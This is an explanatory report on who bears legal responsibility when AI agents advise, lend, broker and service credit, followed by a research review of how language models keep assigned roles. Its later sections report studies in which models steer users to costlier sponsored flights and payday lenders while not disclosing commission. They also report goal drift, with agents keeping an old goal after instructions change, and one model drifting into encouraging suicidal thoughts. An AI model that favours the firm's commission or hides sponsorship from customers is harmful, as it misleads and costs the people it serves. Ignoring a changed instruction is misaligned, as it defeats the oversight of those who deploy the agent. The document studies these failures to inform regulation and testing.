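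The leading current case concerns OppFi, an online lending platform, and FinWise, a bank chartered in Utah. California caps interest at 36% on consumer loans between $2,500 and $9,999, while Utah has no cap, according to Business Law Today's *California Court Finalizes Summary Judgment in Favor of OppFi* (2026). A one-year loan of $5,000, repaid monthly, costs about $1,030 in interest at 36% and about $4,910 at 150%.

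OppFi sued in 2022 to stop California's financial regulator, the DFPI, from enforcing the cap. The DFPI responded with its own claim, asking the court to declare the loans void. According to ABA Banking Journal, the DFPI wanted the court to consider the substance of the arrangement and all the circumstances, but above all which company had the "predominant economic interest" in the loans. The company with that interest is the one that stands to gain or lose most from a loan. OppFi bought a 95% interest and FinWise, the bank, kept 5%, according to Ballard Spahr's *True lender doctrine back in the spotlight* (2026). On a $5,000 loan, the bank's share would be $250.

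In September 2022 the court refused to dismiss the DFPI's claim and said it had to examine the substance of the transaction, according to Inside Class Actions' *California court applies substance over form, allows true lender claim to proceed* (2022). But once the court had the evidence, it ruled for OppFi without a trial, in a tentative decision in February 2026 and a final one on 19 May.

The court asked whether the loans were illegal when they were made, and whether FinWise was only a "dummy" lender. Consumer Finance Monitor's *California court issues final statement of decision rejecting DFPI true lender theory* (2026) lists the facts that decided the case. FinWise approved the loans under its own underwriting, funded them with its own money, kept a share of the risk, approved the marketing and audited OppFi. The court contrasted this with an older case in which the supposed lender had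 contributed no capital and carried no risk. The DFPI also argued that OppFi really funded the loans, through collateral accounts its affiliates maintained. The court found no evidence of this, and noted that the accounts often held too little to cover what FinWise had to fund.

According to PYMNTS's *OppFi Ruling Gives Bank-FinTech Partnerships a Win but Not Final Clarity*, the ruling contains no detailed analysis of predominant economic interest, the DFPI's main argument. Even so, the law firm Manatt, in *An Important Win for Fintech Bank Sponsorships*, considers it significant that a 5% stake was enough, given the challenges to such arrangements in other states.

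The law remains unsettled. The DFPI appealed on 21 July 2026, and the trial ruling sets no statewide precedent, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *California DFPI appeals trial court decision rejecting its true lender theory* (2026). The appeal court may have to decide whether California recognises a true-lender doctrine without legislation. Several other states, including Illinois and Washington, have written the predominant-economic-interest test into statute, so the same 95% purchase could turn out differently there. Colorado and Oregon have taken steps to limit how far out-of-state banks can export their interest rates, as Pillsbury's *California court rejects true lender claim* (2026) reports. If they succeed, a lender will gain less from having a bank's name on the agreement.

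An AI agent would make FinWise's best evidence harder to produce. A bank can approve a web page once, but an agent writes a new sales message for every customer, so the bank would have to approve limits on what the agent can write and keep testing samples of its messages. Underwriting matters more, because if the technology company's agent chose the borrowers and set their rates while the bank only signed the loans, the bank would look much more like a dummy lender.

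### Whose records count

The collapse of Synapse shows the risk when only one company in the chain knows how much money belongs to each customer. Synapse, a US company, connected finance apps to banks. The banks held many customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse kept the ledger of each person's share. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. The next month its main partner bank, Evolve, lost access to Synapse's systems and froze payments, which locked more than 100,000 people out of their money.

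The bankruptcy trustee, a former head of the federal deposit insurer, tried to reconcile the records. Customers had claims to about $265 million, but the banks reported holding only about $180 million for them. Nobody could tell from the ledgers where the rest had gone or which bank should pay whom. Deposit insurance did not help, because it pays when a bank fails and no bank had failed. At the savings app Yotta, 13,725 customers had deposited $64.9 million and learned that they would receive $11.8 million.

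In 2025 the CFPB sued Synapse under the federal ban on unfair practices, because it had not kept adequate records of where customers' money was or made sure its records matched the banks'. Synapse had no money to pay, so the settlement set a penalty of $1. The penalty made its customers eligible for help from a fund the CFPB fills with other companies' penalties. The FDIC had already proposed in September 2024 that banks holding pooled accounts like those holding Synapse customers' money keep accurate records of each owner's share and reconcile them daily.

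In the supermarket's chain, the bank would have the loan application and the servicing company would have the payment history, but only the finance firm would have a record of the conversation in which the agent recommended borrowing. If that firm collapsed, the customer might be unable to prove that anyone had advised them. The bank could reduce this risk by getting a copy of the agent's recommendation with each application, but it would then know about any flaw in the advice and would find it harder to deny responsibility.

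### Who has to act on a message

Goldman Sachs was the lender for the Apple Card, and Apple designed the part that customers saw, including a way to dispute a charge by sending a message in the Wallet app. In June 2020 Apple added a form as a second step. When customers sent the message but did not complete the form, Apple often did not pass the dispute to Goldman.

On 23 October 2024 the CFPB issued orders against both companies. It found that Apple had failed to forward tens of thousands of disputes to Goldman, and that Goldman had mishandled many of those it did receive. Some customers had to keep paying for purchases they disputed, or had wrong information on their credit reports. It also found that the companies had misled customers about interest-free payment plans for Apple devices. Apple paid a $25 million penalty, and Goldman paid a $45 million penalty and had to give customers at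 least $19.8 million. Both settled without admitting the findings.

The CFPB applied a different test to each company. Goldman, as the lender, had duties under the Truth in Lending Act to acknowledge disputes and resolve them within set periods. Apple was not the lender, but the ban on unfair and deceptive practices also covers companies that provide a material service to a lender. Apple's failure to forward the disputes was unfair because customers reasonably thought they had done enough to submit them.

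This is the closest precedent for step 4 of the example. Suppose the customer writes "I'm going to miss a payment" in the supermarket's app, the agent asks for their monthly budget, and the customer never replies. If the software forwards only completed budgets to the servicing company, it repeats Apple's mistake, because the customer's message has already triggered the duty of forbearance. The software should forward the message immediately and collect the budget afterwards.

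The order against Apple might also matter to model suppliers. The US definition of a service provider includes a company that helps design or operate a consumer financial product, but excludes one that offers "a support service of a type provided to businesses generally". A supplier whose model also writes marketing copy and software would rely on that exclusion, but a company that built an agent specifically to collect consumer debts would find that much harder.

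### Who pays for the ranking

In February 2024 the CFPB issued guidance on comparison sites and other digital intermediaries that help people find loans and credit cards. The agency said that an operator could break the ban on abusive practices by steering people towards the products that paid the operator most. It argued that people reasonably rely on a comparison site to act in their interests, and that an operator takes unreasonable advantage of this reliance when it ranks products for its own gain.

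A site's operator could argue that users know advertisers pay for free services, so they don't expect loyalty. The CFPB had issued the guidance without the public consultation that a binding rule needs. In May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the guidance along with 66 other documents. It said it wanted to use guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens.

The withdrawal did not change the statute, which the CFPB and, in many cases, state attorneys general can still enforce. A simpler theory, deception, was also available throughout. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against LendEDU, a site that compared student loans and other products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU had told visitors its rankings were objective while selling positions in them, and LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. The case depended on a false claim about the rankings,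 so the FTC did not need to show that the site owed its visitors any loyalty.

The CFPB's theory fits an agent better than a web page. Visitors to a comparison site see a list and often the word "sponsored". A customer who has told an agent about their debts and receives a single suggestion has more reason to think it was chosen for them. An agent is also harder to check, because there is no fixed ranking for an investigator to copy. The investigator would need the search results the agent received, any payment data in its instructions, and enough conversations to see whether it favored products that paid more commission.

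The safest course for a US firm is therefore the same as under the stricter UK rules for credit brokers. The firm can keep commission data away from whatever ranks the loans and stop the agent from calling a comparison impartial unless it is.

### A product that moved inside the perimeter

Under the UK's rules for "buy now, pay later", the same purchase can carry different protections depending on who supplies the credit. These agreements let a shopper pay in a few interest-free instalments. They were long unregulated because the law exempted interest-free credit repaid within 12 months in no more than 12 instalments. Parliament removed that exemption for third-party lenders from 15 July 2026.

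Lenders such as Klarna and Clearpay now need FCA permission. They must check whether customers can afford the credit, give them key information and help those who fall behind. Customers can take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service. But a shop that provides the instalment credit itself remains exempt, and most shops that offer another company's instalments at the checkout don't need a broker's licence to do so.

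A customer who buys a £300 washing machine in three instalments of £100 gets an affordability check and access to the ombudsman if a third-party lender provides the credit, but neither if the shop provides it on identical terms. An AI shopping agent that chose between these options would also be choosing the customer's protections, possibly based on which checkout was quicker.

The broking exemption is for businesses that sell the goods. It would be hard to apply to the owner of an independent agent that finds a washing machine in a shop and picks the credit, because the owner sells only the introduction. A developer that copied a shop's checkout process into such an agent could therefore become a credit broker, even though the shop was not one.

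### The licensed firm and its managers

UK regulators hold the licensed firm and its senior managers responsible even for an agent that a supplier built. Albu reports that the FCA expects firms to show they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the regulator would use existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime, to hold bosses responsible.

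To act against a senior manager for a firm's breach, the FCA must show that the manager was responsible for the activity in which it occurred and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Responsibility is harder to show when one agent has four roles. A firm may have separate managers for investments, lending and collections, all relying on an agent that a technology department maintains. If the agent's advice assumes a loan at 7% and the lending system charges 11%, the error is not clearly the responsibility of either the investment manager or the lending manager.

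The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the rules prescribe no senior manager responsibility for AI, so each firm must decide who owns that risk. A firm could make one person responsible for the whole agent, but that person would need authority over advice, lending and collections. It could also leave each role with its existing manager and name someone to answer for the handovers between roles. The second arrangement fits the regime better, because the managers who know the suitability and affordability rules would stay accountable for complying with them.

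A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) expects the regime to stay as it is, with clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI. Mills considers personal accountability particularly useful in a technological arms race, when a firm might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly. A company can budget for a fine more easily than for a penalty on the person who approved the launch. The review also suggests that better testing tools, including checks on suppliers' models, could help managers show they had taken reasonable steps.

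### The model supplier

The supplier is much less exposed. It usually has a contract with the firm but not with the firm's customer, so the customer complains to the firm, which may then try to recover its losses from the supplier. How much the firm recovers depends on the contract, which may cap the supplier's liability.

The UK can regulate some suppliers directly. Under the critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a company whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and the regulators then oversee the services it provides to the sector. Mills says that cloud companies and providers of newer technologies could qualify. The regime is meant to keep services running, so it would be relevant if a model went offline at hundreds of banks but would not help a customer whom the model had wrongly advised to borrow. Financial firms that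 use these suppliers keep their own responsibilities.

This arrangement holds responsible the company that chose the agent's role, instructions and tools, which is usually the one best able to prevent the harm. It works less well when the fault lies in the model. If a supplier's update made the model more likely to give personal recommendations, every firm using it could breach the rules in the same week, and each would have to discover the problem separately. Firms can partly protect themselves by demanding notice of updates and testing each version before customers use it.

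### Agents that customers connect themselves

Some trading platforms, such as Robinhood, hold customers responsible for the agents they connect. Sophie Gerber, who runs an Australian regulatory reporting company, told Adoni that giving an agent permission makes a person responsible "as though you did it yourself". She thinks a customer would be very unlikely to get an agent's trades treated as invalid.

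Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni also interviewed, expects responsibility to depend on who has capability, control and the ability to prevent harm. On that view, a platform that decides what a connected agent can do keeps some responsibility for the result. Robinhood limits the money an agent can reach and lets its support staff compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did.

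These views conflict less than they seem to, because a trade can bind the customer even if the platform has broken its own duty. A US securities broker must still execute orders properly and keep records, whoever sends the orders. It is less clear who owes the best-interest duty, which applies when the broker makes a recommendation. A broker that only receives an order from someone else's agent can say it recommended nothing, and the agent's developer may say it only supplied software. The customer could then receive something very like personal advice without any company accepting an adviser's duties for it.

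Members of Congress put this problem to the SEC in a letter of 23 June 2026. Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues noted that platforms' disclosures disclaim any control, supervision or audit of the agents that customers connect. Their 13 questions include:

- what obligations and liability AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors;
- whether a customer's use of a third-party agent relieves the broker of any of its duties;
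- when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser;
- whether the companies that provide or control such agents must act in the user's best interest.

They asked for written answers by 31 July and asked whether Congress needed to pass new legislation. They also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. Three weeks earlier, Senator Mark Warner had written to the Treasury Secretary about agents across the financial sector. Warner (2026) asked the Treasury to bring interested parties together, arguing that unclear regulation puts institutions and their customers at risk.

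SEC staff have addressed the related question of when an interface that prepares crypto securities transactions must register as a broker. SIFMA (2026), the trade association for US securities firms, welcomed their effort but asked the SEC to consult the public and adopt a formal rule, which would last longer than a staff statement.

In the UK, the FCA has told firms to prepare for customers' AI agents. According to Albu, firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions at all, and what liabilities would follow.

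Payments show why the customer's permission needs to be precise. A UK bank must generally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. Suppose the customer tells their own agent to pay no more than £300 a month towards the loan, and it pays £3,000. If the bank had a record of the £300 limit, the customer would have a strong claim that they never authorised the larger payment. If the customer gave the limit only to the agent, the bank received what looked like a valid instruction. Mills says existing payment frameworks assume a human approves each payment. According to Business Quarter, the FCA advises consumers to find out what protection they would have before they use such a service.

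### What the customer can recover

According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA has warned that AI can blur "the protections consumers receive in relation to their finances and data". Those protections depend on which company acted, what role it had, and whether it can still pay.

The two UK bodies that matter most are the Financial Ombudsman Service and the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS). The Ombudsman Service is free for customers, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. The FSCS pays some customers of firms that have collapsed. In every row of the table except the last, the invented customer deals with a UK firm.

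| What went wrong | If the company rejects the complaint | If the company has collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable advice about the share fund | Ombudsman | FSCS, up to £85,000 |
| Poor advice about the card debt | Ombudsman | FSCS for some debt management work |
| Misleading comparison of unsecured loans | Ombudsman | No FSCS cover |
| Loan the customer could not afford | Ombudsman | No FSCS cover |
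| Unfair treatment in arrears | Ombudsman | No FSCS cover |
| Bad answer from an unlicensed general-purpose chatbot | Usually only the courts | No FSCS cover |

While a licensed firm is solvent, the agent's role makes little difference to whether the ombudsman can hear a complaint. The ombudsman also covers activities ancillary to the regulated ones, including advice, so a firm can't easily avoid a complaint being heard by arguing that a message was only guidance. The role still determines the standard the ombudsman applies. For example, an adviser may have to compensate a customer for recommending a loan that a lender could properly have offered.

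When a firm has failed, how much a customer recovers can depend heavily on the role in which the firm acted. When the payday lender Wonga failed in 2018, borrowers to whom it had lent irresponsibly had no FSCS cover and eventually received 4.3% of what it owed them. At that rate, a customer with a £2,000 claim for an unaffordable loan would receive £86, although one who still owed the lender money might recover more by setting the claim against the debt. If the £2,000 loss came from unsuitable investment advice instead, the FSCS could pay all of it.

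The customer in the example might have both kinds of claim. If the agent wrote "I'd keep your global share fund and borrow to clear the cards", it gave investment advice that led to a loan. The customer could then recover either £2,000 or £86, depending on whether the firm had kept a record of that sentence and whether the FSCS accepted that the advice had caused the loss.

When a chain of companies is involved, the customer also has to complain about the right one. The ombudsman could consider the finance firm's advice and the bank's affordability check, but as complaints against two separate businesses, each of which might blame the other. It may be unable to consider a complaint against the supermarket unless the supermarket has its own licence or a principal that accepted responsibility for what its app did. People who rely on a general-purpose chatbot have even less recourse. PYMNTS's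 *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) contrasts them with clients of a licensed adviser, who has a duty of care and carries professional indemnity insurance. Mills notes that consumer law may sometimes provide a remedy, but how well it works for AI depends on the context.

In the United States, the agent's role can determine where a customer takes a dispute. Securities brokers must generally accept arbitration through FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, if a customer requests it. Investment advisers have no such general obligation, so their clients go to court or to whatever forum the contract names. The CFPB forwards complaints about loans to the company and publishes many of them but, unlike the UK ombudsman, does not decide them. A US customer with a dispute over one conversation about a fund and a loan might therefore have to pursue it in two places.

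## How well language models keep to an assigned role

A firm that wants its agent to perform one role at a time would normally first write the role into the agent's instructions. At step 1 of the example, the instructions might read "You are an adviser. Recommend only what suits the customer", and at step 3 "You present loans from our own lending arm." Researchers have measured how reliably models follow such instructions, though mostly outside finance.

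### How a model receives a role

The developer usually puts the role in the system prompt, the opening instructions that the customer does not normally see. The software labels each message by its source, such as the developer, the user or a tool, using special markers that the model learns in training. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) shows that each family of models uses different markers.

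Developers also train models to prioritize instructions from some sources over others, in an order called an instruction hierarchy. For example, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss ranks system messages first, then messages from the developer, the user, the model itself and tools, according to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026). If the firm's instructions limit the agent to presenting loans and the customer writes "forget that, just be my adviser", a model that follows the hierarchy should decline to switch roles.

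Models learn from examples which instruction to follow when two conflict. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used one model to rewrite half of the user messages so that they contradicted the system prompt. It then rewarded a second model for working out which instruction should take priority and following it, while still helping with the rest of the request.

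The training is only partly effective. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes earlier tests in which performance dropped sharply when instructions conflicted, and stating the order of priority in the prompt helped little. *Position, Role or Label?* reports that the best of 13 models scored 42.7% on a test with up to twelve levels of priority.

A hierarchy also resolves conflicts only between sources of different rank. In the invented example, the firm first tells the agent to advise and later tells it to lend. Because both instructions come from the same source, the model has to treat the second as replacing the first.

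### Why the role is only a tendency

A language model has only the text in its input to indicate its current role, whereas an ordinary program can store the role as a value, such as "lender", and check it before every action. The model uses all of that text to calculate how likely each possible next piece of text is. The instruction "You are a lender" shifts those probabilities, but so do the customer's messages, the tool results and the model's own earlier replies. After twenty messages of advice, more advice may still be the most likely continuation, even if the system prompt now names a different role.

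A model that can state its role may still depart from it. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) examines cases in which models repeat their constraints correctly when asked but break them in their work. A firm therefore can't test whether its agent keeps to its role just by asking it what that role is.

Where the role appears in the input also matters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied an AI agent whose assigned character was no longer in the system-level instructions but still appeared in the conversation. Having this information did not guarantee that the model would answer as the character. Something similar could happen if a firm's software shortened a long conversation and kept a note that "the assistant is acting as servicer" but lost the original instruction.

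### Persona directions inside the model

Researchers can also look for a role in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on model training, explains how to build a persona vector. Researchers collect activations from responses that show a trait and from responses that don't, average each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector, which they can use to monitor the trait, or to strengthen or suppress it without retraining the model.

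Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to whole characters in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role from each model. In all three models, the main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the model's default character, the helpful assistant. The researchers defined the "assistant axis" as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across the other roles.

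Coding and other bounded tasks kept the models close to their assistant character. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the models' internal activations within their normal range reduced such responses without making the models less capable. The researchers concluded that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character.

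This matters most for step 4 of the example, because people who are about to miss a payment are often distressed. However, the axis measures distance from a general assistant, and the four regulated roles probably all lie near the assistant end, where Lu and colleagues found consultants and reviewers. A firm could use the axis to detect that its servicing agent was behaving strangely, but probably not that the agent had started giving investment advice. A firm with access to the model's activations could try to build a separate persona vector for each regulated role, but suppliers of closed models do not usually provide that access.

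### Whether the role fades in a long conversation

Role drift is a model's gradual departure from the role its instructions assign. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured it by having two copies of a model talk to each other under different system prompts (*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*). For example, one copy might be told "Always reply in French" and the other to be joyful. After eight rounds, they returned to each round, replaced the last message with a test question, and used a short program to score how well the answer followed the original instruction.

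Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds and gradually began to follow those of the other copy it was talking to. GPT-3.5 drifted too. The suspected cause is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next. In a smaller LLaMA model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within a reply but dropped from one turn to the next. This correlation doesn't show that the drop causes the drift, and these models date from 2023.

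In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested instead whether models still solve a task when the user reveals it gradually. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or querying a database into pieces, and a simulated user supplied at most one piece per turn. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average performance was about 90% when the model received the full instructions at once and 65% when it received them in pieces.

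Performance fell even in two-turn conversations, so length alone was not the cause. The models guessed at missing details, offered a full answer too early and then relied on that answer when new facts arrived. Customers also reveal their finances bit by bit. If the customer in the example asks about the card debt and mentions the redundancies only four messages later, the agent may already have recommended a loan. The experiment suggests the agent could then stick to that recommendation, although the tasks tested did not include financial advice.

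Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between what users mean and what models assume, rather than a lack of ability. A method based on that diagnosis greatly reduced the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer piecemeal requests as they would answer complete ones, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. Both results suggest developers can fix much of the problem, but Chen and colleagues note that even frontier models still had it.

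*SEQUOR* (2026) comes closer to a regulated workflow because it tests whether models keep following rules that change during a conversation. When the researchers added or replaced rules at random points, accuracy fell by an average of 27% between the first and last turns. Models did worse when rules accumulated than when they received all the rules at once. The firm's duties in the invented example also accumulate.

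Each time the rules were completely replaced, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, but it then often fell faster than before. Restating a role when the agent switches to it may therefore help for only a few messages. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a technique for adjusting how strongly a model follows an instruction, also found that the effect of an instruction given once weakened over ten turns. Training on longer conversations kept the score between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, while without that training it was 0.75 by the tenth turn.

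Some newer models are much better at maintaining the quality of their help over a long conversation. *PASK* (2026) measured this quality in conversations of up to 60 turns. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 85.6 in the first four turns to 89.2 in turns 9 to 12, while smaller models' scores were more likely to fall. The scores did not measure whether the models kept to a role.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested a task closer to an assigned role. AI agents managed a simulated share portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to put the environment first. Over 30 steps, only the oldest model, GPT-4o mini, drifted from its instructions, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed essentially no drift.

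Recent models, then, can follow a single clear instruction throughout a conversation of ordinary length, even under pressure. The 2024 results are a poor guide to how quickly such a model will stop acting as an adviser. The example is harder because the firm changes the model's role partway through.

### Whether a model can drop its old role

The trading simulation comes from *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025), which found that models drifted more after a planned change of goal. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message that repeated one token many times. The models then drifted less, so the distance between the instruction and the decision could not explain the effect. The researchers concluded that the models were mainly continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

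Menon and colleagues measured drift from the share of the portfolio invested in line with the instructions:

*drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money following the goal − money against it) ÷ total money*

A score of 0 means all the money is invested in line with the goal, and a score of 1 means none is. A portfolio with 80% in the right shares scores 0.2.

In the researchers' closest test to a role switch, a model first maximised profit for 15 steps. They then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, left the earlier conversation in place and ran ten more steps. Throughout, the model received messages in the simulation that pushed against its current goal.

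| Model | After the system prompt changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | Reliably adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without extended reasoning | Reliably adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | Usually adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning | Consistently kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Consistently kept the old goal |

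Models nearly always followed one goal completely instead of mixing the two. If the same happened in lending, a firm could change an agent's prompt from adviser to lender and the agent could carry on advising. Whether the agent switched roles could depend on whether extended reasoning was on, and firms sometimes turn it off to save money and time.

In another version, the system prompt described the change of goal in advance, and the model had to recognise when to switch. Most newer models recognised when to switch, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 then followed the new goal imperfectly. The task was harder when the models took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. After the longer simulation, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

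The other models often identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the shares left over from the old goal. An AI agent that moved from broker to servicer might make a similar mistake, such as answering questions about payments correctly while leaving a loan application from its earlier role open with an outside lender. A reviewer who checked only its new messages would think the switch had worked.

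A model's tendency to follow the system prompt over the user did not predict whether it would switch goals when the system prompt changed. In a separate test, Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B was the next best at following it, yet had failed to switch when the system prompt changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, even though it had switched reliably. A firm would therefore have to test separately whether its agent changes role when the firm tells it to and whether it refuses to change when the customer asks.

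The size of the problem also depends on the task. When the researchers repeated the tests with models that prioritised patients in a simulated emergency department, most models recovered well from another model's drift. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The goals in the tests were also clearer than regulated roles usually are. Profit and low emissions were direct opposites in the portfolio simulation, whereas an adviser and a lender may discuss the same loan and differ only in what they must consider and disclose.

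### Tests of financial roles

No published experiment appears to have tested a switch between regulated financial roles. Two 2026 studies test other changes within a conversation. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* switches a model's assigned personality once and then tests its traits and reasoning. *Beyond Continuity* asks models to label each user message as a continuation or a move to a new topic and persona. Recognizing such shifts would help an agent notice when a question about payments had turned into a request for advice, but it would not establish which duties apply.

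*RoleFUZZER* (2026) includes one fixed financial role, a licensed adviser who must put the client first, understand the client's finances before advising and stay within the scope of financial advice. If a client mentions a family conflict, the adviser may acknowledge it in a sentence or two and must then return to financial planning. That rule could be wrong for a servicer, who may need to ask about an illness or separation to arrange suitable forbearance. A model that passes the test as an adviser could therefore still have to behave quite differently at step 4.

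A model can also sound like an adviser without doing the job properly. *One Size Fits None* (2026) gave models client profiles and asked them for investment advice. The models based their recommendations mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance and largely neglected other factors, such as the client's resources and when they would need the money. Advice that neglects a client's resources could breach the UK suitability rules. The models gave their advice in one reply, so the study does not show whether they would do better if they could ask questions.

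*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) gave agents 23 personas based on gender, origin, religion or profession, and found that these personas could measurably harm performance on tasks such as shopping and managing databases. Telling an agent "You are a senior loan officer" may therefore affect the quality of its work as well as its tone, so a firm should test the agent with and without that instruction.

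### Whose interest the model favours

Role problems cost customers the most when the model's instructions favour the firm. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with flights. A system prompt made the model a booking assistant and encouraged but did not require it to favour airlines that paid the company commission. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

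Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The table shows five of the newest models in the study, all from 2025. The middle column covers a second experiment, in which the customer had already chosen an unsponsored flight. It shows what share of the replies that mentioned a sponsored alternative failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Did not clearly disclose the sponsorship | Recommended a sponsored payday lender |
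|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | About 37% | At least 60% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | About 69% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | About 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | About 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | About 98% | 0–1% |

No model did best on every measure. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the sponsored flight least often and almost never recommended the payday lenders, but it was the worst of the five at disclosure. A firm therefore cannot assume that an agent whose recommendations look fair will also disclose commission to customers, as UK credit brokers must. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves, so checking only the facts the models stated would miss their misleading omissions.

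The payday-loan experiment is closest to the invented example. A person in serious financial trouble asked for help, and the system prompt instructed the model to promote particular payday lenders when "necessary for the user's benefit". That condition gave the models a reason not to mention the loans, but every model except Claude Opus 4.5 still recommended them often.

To separate the influences on the flight recommendation, the researchers varied the customer's wealth and the rate of commission. They modelled the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation, a measure that rises with its probability, as:

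*log-odds = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price*

Here α is the model's baseline leaning towards the sponsor, and β and γ are the weights it gives to the customer's cost and the company's commission. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but they responded less consistently to the commission rate. Lowering the commission might therefore do little to correct an agent that its instructions had already biased towards the sponsor.

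The equation also suggests that a model may be more likely to follow an instruction to favour the firm in the loan example than in the flight tests, because the price difference is smaller. The sponsored flights cost about twice as much as the alternatives, while total repayments on the firm's loan are only £417, or about 4%, higher than on the outside loan. This is an inference, because the researchers did not ask models to compare loans.

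Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). When a customer could not afford either flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one about 32% of the time. A lending agent normally has access to the customer's income, so a firm would need to check whether its agent recommends the firm's own loan more often at some income levels than at others.

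Instructions to act only for the customer reduced sponsored recommendations from most models, though many still recommended some sponsored flights. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, such instructions usually increased the rate of sponsored recommendations, often to above 90%. A firm therefore cannot assume that adding "always put the customer first" to its prompt will reduce the conflict.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, including two that Qwen released in February and April 2026. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. They promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The payday figures come from a keyword search, so they include a few replies that named a lender only to advise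 against it.

The replication also shows how easily such measurements can go wrong. In the first attempt, the model that graded the replies reached its length limit before giving a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of the roughly 65% that the original paper implied. A firm that graded its own agent this way could wrongly conclude that the agent had no problem.

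Maier and colleagues found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored flight recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. A table of total repayments might similarly make models more likely to recommend the cheaper loan. It would not help the person in financial trouble, who may be best off without a loan and may have nothing to compare.

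Sponsors can also influence a newer model that has no instruction to favour them. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested AI agents that shopped for a user on a simulated website. Without commercial pressures, GPT-5.6 Sol on a low setting bought the best product every time. When the site put its preferred products in labelled sponsored slots near the top of the results, the rate fell to 63.3%. One inferior product went from no purchases in 60 trials to 48 when the researchers moved it into a sponsored slot. An agent acting as broker could have the same problem if a loan marketplace sold the top positions in its search results.

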